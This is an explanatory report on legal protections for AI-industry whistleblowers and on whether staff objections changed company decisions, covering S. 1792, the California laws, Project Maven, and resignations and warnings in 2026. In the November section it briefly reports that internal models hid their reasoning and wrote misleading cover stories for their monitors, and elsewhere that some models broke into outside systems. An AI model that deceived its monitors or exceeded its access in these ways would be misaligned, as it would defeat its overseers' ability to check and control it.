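The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would create a federal whistleblower law specifically for people who work in AI, including researchers. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job.

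The bill protects two kinds of report. The first concerns an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise obtain advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's weak security is an example. The second concerns an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger need not be illegal or catastrophic. On a literal reading, though, a researcher who is the first to notice a danger may not yet be able to report a failure, because nobody has had a chance to respond.

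Under the bill, a researcher could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to act. The bill doesn't mention journalists or evaluators such as METR. No contract could waive her rights or force her into private arbitration first.

If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. If she earned $400,000 a year and won after six months out of work, double back pay would be $400,000. She might also have lost 3,000 unvested shares worth $100 each, or $300,000 in total, and the bill doesn't specify whether a court should count them.

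She would first have to complain to the Labor Department under the procedure that Congress created for aviation workers, which gives them 90 days to file. That procedure can be slow. Wilson and colleagues report that the government took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, a whistleblower at Boeing. S. 1792 would let a researcher go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions a six-year time limit, but that limit applies to the lawsuit, so the 90-day deadline probably matters more to a researcher.

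Supporters of the bill want this kind of law to go further. Wilson and colleagues want it to cover reports that a company has broken its public commitments, protect interns, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, and require companies to tell staff about their rights. S. 1792 does none of this explicitly. They also point out that aviation workers can refuse work they reasonably believe would break safety rules, a right that would be useful to someone told to start an unmonitored test. Bullock and Arnold want a secure government hotline or office for AI reports, with procedures for acting on them. This may be the most valuable addition, because protecting a researcher does little good if the official who reads her report can't understand it.

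Companies might object that the bill would expose their trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues reply that officials can receive secrets without passing them to competitors. Their argument is mostly convincing for reports to a regulator, but a little less so for reports to Congress, where a member may have good political reasons to publicise what she learns.

### What happens when this Congress ends

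In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent before the election recess, according to Legal 500. This procedure is quick, but any single member can block it (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November.

If S. 1792 hasn't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a senator will have to introduce it again. Its best remaining chance is the annual defence bill, to which Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed a nearly identical amendment in June. Congress almost always passes a defence bill, but many people want to add provisions to it. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Senator John Kennedy said in September that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably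 in the weeks after them too.

The next Congress may be more sympathetic to the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate. Four of the bill's seven sponsors listed by BillTrack50 are Democrats. Democrats would still need some Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require in the Senate, and the president would have to sign the bill.

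### If federal law overrides the states

Congress could also weaken the protection that researchers already have. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House proposal to override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws.

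Section 1102.5 would probably survive, because it applies to all employers and doesn't regulate how anyone builds AI. It also protects reports of federal violations, so it would cover a California engineer who reported a breach of the new federal rules. SB 53 is at greater risk. It doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and a judge might have to decide whether its protection for people who report catastrophic dangers would remain in force without its safety rules. If Congress removed those rules without replacing them, the engineer would have much less to report.

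The proposals have moved in the states' favour since the summer. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's revision of 19 November would let state laws that are more protective stand. It also describes a Utah bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue. The White House told a state senator in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

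### One test and two employees

Suppose a large, privately held California lab is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills overnight, and nobody reads the alerts. Its published framework doesn't promise that anyone will, and the test breaks no other law. An alignment researcher, whose job is to assess how models might escape control, and a product engineer, who designs the screens customers will use, have both read the logs. Both reasonably believe that an escaped model could do more than $1 billion of damage. Each writes to the state attorney general and, after a month without an answer, sends the same account to a journalist.

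| What they do | Alignment researcher | Product engineer | Either of them, if S. 1792 became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the attorney general about the lawful danger | SB 53 protects her | Neither California law clearly protects him | Protection, if they reasonably believe the company failed to respond properly |
| Tell the attorney general that the test breaks the company's framework | SB 53 and section 1102.5 both protect her | Section 1102.5 protects him | Protection, on the same condition |
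| Tell the journalist | No protection from any of these laws | No protection from any of these laws | No protection |

The difference in protection in the first row is hard to defend. The two employees have the same evidence and tell the same official, but the company can lawfully fire only one of them for it. The middle row covers a hypothetical case in which the framework did promise overnight monitoring. The law would then protect the engineer, so he should read the framework closely before he writes to anyone.

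The researcher doesn't lose the protection for her first report by talking to the journalist. But if the company fires her, it has to prove that it would have done so even if she had never written to the attorney general. That might have been hard before the article appeared, but the company can now say that it fired her for leaking confidential information, and a judge may well believe it.

Their position would be different elsewhere. In New York, both would generally be protected if they reported the danger to the attorney general after raising it with the company. In London, both might have a case after speaking to the journalist, if a tribunal thought that doing so was reasonable. In Paris, they would need to link the test to a breach of EU law.

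### Whom to tell

Reporting a concern outside the company helps only if the recipient can do something about the problem, and the most powerful recipients are not always the safest to approach.

| Recipient | What they can do | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Demand records and sue, and in California seek fines under SB 53 | Whether the law covers her job and the kind of danger |
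| SEC | Investigate misleading statements to investors, and sometimes pay an award | Whether the problem involves investors |
| European AI Office | Demand information from companies and fine them | Whether the AI Act applies |
| Member of Congress | Question the company and draw public attention to it | Which law, if any, protects the conversation |
| Lawyer | Advise her in confidence and contact officials for her | Whether the lawyer has handled whistleblowing cases |
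| Support organisation | Help her find a lawyer and explain how others managed | Whether the person she speaks to is a lawyer |
| Journalist | Publish the facts and keep her name out of the article | Whether the details would identify her |

When Democrats take over the committees in January, their chairs will be able to pursue subpoenas, and several have promised to investigate AI companies. Section 1102.5 also covers testimony to a public body that is holding a hearing or inquiry. An employee whose report concerns a breach of law might therefore be safer answering a committee's questions than sending it documents unasked.

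Support organisations can help people who don't know where to start. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up* directs readers to its Contact Hub, which lists lawyers who take whistleblowing cases for free. One of the hub's partners, The Signals Network, recommends getting legal and other support as early as possible, even for people who plan to stay anonymous. These organisations may also notice a pattern that no individual can see. Ten more Boeing employees came forward after Joshua Dean, a whistleblower there, died, and Wilson and colleagues think their complaints would have been harder for the company to dismiss if they had raised them together. But someone who describes a confidential test to an adviser who isn't a lawyer may be breaking her contract without any legal protection.

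Journalists can reach the public faster than any official. AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which people at AI and technology companies raised concerns anonymously through the press. A reporter can refuse to name a source but can't stop the company from identifying that person. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could read internal messages and documents, and used it to compare news stories based on leaks with the information particular employees could access.

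Advisers recommend seeing a lawyer before any of these steps, including a report inside the company, because early mistakes are hard to correct. A researcher may miss a 90-day deadline, tell her manager when she needed to tell the SEC first, or copy a document that she could have described. She may also keep quiet unnecessarily. One AI employee quoted by Wilson and colleagues believed that using government channels would have broken the company's confidentiality agreements, although such agreements generally can't stop someone from reporting a crime to the authorities.

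Her first message to a lawyer needn't reveal anything about the model:

> I work on safety testing at an AI company in San Francisco. I think a test planned for next week is dangerous, but I don't know whether it breaks any law. I told my manager in writing on Monday and he disagreed. I haven't copied any documents or spoken to anyone outside. Does SB 53 cover my job, and whom can I tell before the test starts? I can send you my employment contract and the company's published safety framework.

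She should send it from her own phone and account, because the company may be able to read anything she writes on its systems.

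## Whether companies changed course after researchers spoke

A company may change its plans a week after its researchers protest, even if it had intended to all along. It may also change them because of a private objection that outsiders never hear about. If the manager who received the note about overnight alerts adopted the proposed rule, the test would be safer, but no newspaper would report it. Anyone relying on the public record will therefore credit protests with some changes they didn't cause and miss many changes that private objections caused. They will also miss most of the objections that failed.

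### What would count as evidence

Timing is the easiest evidence to find, but it is much weaker during a crisis, when a company may announce safety measures often. If a company announces measures at random times, about once every three months, the chance that at least one falls within five days of a protest is only about 5 per cent, so a measure that came that quickly would be some evidence that the protest influenced it. If the company announces about one a week, the chance rises to about 51 per cent.

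Dated drafts and minutes are better evidence because they can show what executives had decided before the protest and whether anyone mentioned it in the meeting. Companies rarely publish these records, though a court can force them to.

Decision-makers sometimes explain their decisions, and they are most believable when the explanation goes against their own interests. An executive who admits that a protest forced her to change course encourages more protests. If she instead says she had already reached the same opinion, that may be true, but she would have reason to say it either way.

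It also helps to compare companies where researchers protested with companies where nobody did. If both made the same change, the protest probably wasn't necessary. The comparison is rough because staff may be more willing to protest where they expect managers to listen, and companies with such managers might have changed anyway.

### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a US Defense Department programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to cancel the project immediately and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". About a dozen people resigned over the following weeks.

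On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it ran out in 2019. According to Gizmodo's report of the meeting, she said Google wouldn't choose to take on Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Such a plain admission from an executive is good evidence that the protest worked. Six days later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

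The employees got less than they had asked for. Google finished the contract, and its new principles allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training. Google had always described its work on Maven as non-offensive, so the principles might not have ruled that out either.

The money at stake probably mattered as well. Greene reportedly told staff that Maven was worth about $9 million, although leaked emails showed that colleagues hoped it would lead to far more. In February 2019, Microsoft employees asked their company to abandon a $479 million contract for army headsets. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, refused, saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect them. The Microsoft letter also began with far fewer signatures than Google's, so the difference in contract value can't be the whole explanation.

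The protest did little to change what the military could do, because Palantir, a data-analysis company, and other contractors carried on with Maven. It worked for engineers who wanted Google to stay out of the programme, but not for those who wanted to stop it altogether.

Google's limits had some effect at first. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a military cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the required certifications, so the principles may not have been the only reason. By December 2022 it had won a share of the successor contract. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

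On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of uses it would not pursue from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In the revised principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer ruled out weapons. In December 2025 the Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a service that offers AI models to its three million staff, starting with Google's Gemini.

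Google's ban had lasted six years and eight months, a long time in this industry, but it was only a policy on a website. Someone who joined the company in 2019 because of the ban had nothing in her contract that required Google to keep it.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the AI industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. According to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff had but kept racing because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He wanted the companies to coordinate and suggested that they might have to stop improving their models' capabilities for a while, according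 to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

It is easy to believe that the Anthropic whistleblower was sincere, because he left before any of his shares in the company vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had worked there for only four months and that employees had to stay for six before any shares vested. If he had waited two more months, he would have had some Anthropic shares just before the company's stock market debut on 19 November. He did still own shares in OpenAI.

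Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." An investigator could do very little with this concern, because it doesn't identify a test, a decision or a document. But colleagues could easily endorse it in public, since they wouldn't have to reveal a secret to do so.

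Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He thought the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said that more senior employees were more concerned. The Irish Times reported that one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that "Jacob took the group chat public".

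Company leaders spoke within days. That week, Sam Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had widely recognised safety standards. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, quickly agreed.

The companies had been moving in this direction since July, although the facts above, taken alone, would suggest that Coxon changed the minds of three chief executives in four days. The chronology below draws on Nolan, NDTV's *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Fears* and Huamani's (2026) *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

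| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | Altman says on a podcast that the industry may have to pace AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorse the Pacing the Frontier letter |
| July and August | Both companies pause some evaluations after their models break into outside systems. OpenAI slows some development work |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a model significantly more powerful than Astra |
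| 6 September | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says he favours voluntary slowdowns and binding rules |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| Later that week | Altman tells staff that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay, and Altman and Musk agree with it |

The strongest evidence against crediting Coxon is Pachocki's post, which appeared two days before Coxon resigned. Altman also said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Those discussions would then have started before Coxon's post too.

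Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that his essay repeats much of Coxon's diagnosis without naming him. According to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*, Amodei later told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and took the resignation as a criticism of the whole industry. That is a mild reading of the resignation, since Coxon had written that neither company was acting responsibly. Amodei's reported remarks also aren't an admission that the resignation influenced him.

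He could have written 3,800 words in four days. His promise to admit outside evaluators probably took longer, since lawyers and security staff would normally have to consider it. Dated drafts of the essay would show how much he added after 8 September.

xAI offers a rough comparison, since Musk endorsed Amodei's essay although few of his staff appear to have signed the July letter. A chief executive evidently doesn't need a staff revolt to post a few words of agreement.

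Coxon probably had more effect on when the leaders spoke, and how many people were listening, than on what they believed. His posts had more than 115 million views within about a day, and employees took the opportunity to press executives for a pause. Altman's remarks to staff look most like a direct response, because some of the employees he addressed were asking for a pause. Executives largely did not meet this demand. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and the only step he promised to take without his rivals was to admit the evaluators.

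### The November warnings

Anonymous employees made a narrower complaint two months later. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, reported that many people at the two companies no longer believed their newest internal models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in some internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning, and others wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

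The sources disagreed on a remedy. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were and feared they would choose profit over safety.

Two dozen sources are enough to establish that the debate was happening, but not to show how many employees took each side. Some of Mills's sources on the debate worked outside both companies.

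OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," that the company might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more time for security.

Politicians reacted the same day. Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii said delaying action until the new year was indefensible, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

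Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with limits on AI's role in improving itself, and announced several steps that Anthropic would take without waiting for the law. According to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment.

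Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Mathur also reports that Anthropic will assess how a significant new algorithm affects monitorability before using it in training. Mikita Balesni and his colleagues had been asking for something close to this at OpenAI before they were dismissed.

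People inside Anthropic were questioning whether to train new models at all before it postponed training one, so the internal debate Mills described in Axios might have caused the delay. The article itself can't have, because Anthropic told her about the delay before she published. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision, which removes one other explanation, but he doesn't say who proposed the delay or what they had read.

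He had other motives too. He presented the measures as a demonstration of his proposed law, and a company can more credibly ask Congress to impose a restriction on everyone if it has already accepted that restriction itself. Critics had complained in September that such rules would protect Anthropic's lead and hold back smaller competitors. Staff may still have influenced him, since an executive may adopt his researchers' proposal partly because it helps him in Washington.

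A six-week delay is a real disadvantage when, as Amodei says, American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic accepted the delay less than two weeks after going public, with new shareholders watching.

Its promise about self-improvement is much weaker. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the driver ought to stop. If self-improving AI needed six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waiting periods would add 84 days in all. Amodei called the rule a small first step and an experiment, which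 is fair, but being an experiment also makes it easy to end.

### What the objections won

The table compares the main changes in the three episodes. Its last column covers whether staff caused each change, not whether the change was large enough.

| Change | Objection that came before it | How long it lasted | Evidence that staff caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled work: Google lets the Maven contract lapse | Thousands of staff ask the company to drop one contract | Google did not renew it, but the programme continued without Google | Strong, including an executive's reported admission |
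| Rule: Google won't build AI for weapons | The same letter asks for a written policy | June 2018 to February 2025 | Strong for its adoption |
| Words: Amodei and Altman call for a slower pace | One researcher resigns over the industry's direction | Amodei repeated his call in November | Weak, except perhaps for the timing |
| Rule: a 14-day wait before new models help with capabilities research | Staff and outsiders object to the race towards self-improving AI | Announced on 30 November 2026 | Weak |
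| Delay: Anthropic postpones pretraining | Staff debate whether to train new models | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Plausible, but no account of the decision mentions it |

The clearest result came when Google staff asked the company to end one specific contract. Managers could do that without agreeing with the staff about war, and everyone could see whether they had done it. OpenAI's retreat over its exit agreements in 2024 was similar, since the complaint was about particular clauses that became hard to defend once the documents were published. Coxon objected to the AI race as a whole and received a good deal of agreement from people who were still taking part in it.

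A precise request can still fail. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in were also specific, but executives put the release schedule first. Their warning was private, whereas the Maven letter had thousands of signatures and became public, so Google could have lost recruits and staff by refusing. With so few cases, nobody can say how much each difference mattered.

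Company statements were the quickest change to win, and staff can cite them later. An OpenAI employee, for example, can now quote Altman's pledge on evaluators if the company offers them less than he promised. A written rule lasts longer, but the executives who adopt it can usually repeal it, as Google did after military work became more attractive and its staff lost some of their power. Employees who win such a rule could also ask the company to promise six months' public notice before weakening it, which would at least give them time to object again.

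A company that delays training needs to set a condition for starting as well as a date. Amodei says that Anthropic wants a higher standard of alignment and security before it trains the next generation of models. If pretraining begins in January, an employee can ask what the company required, who checked that the requirement had been met, and what result would have postponed training further.
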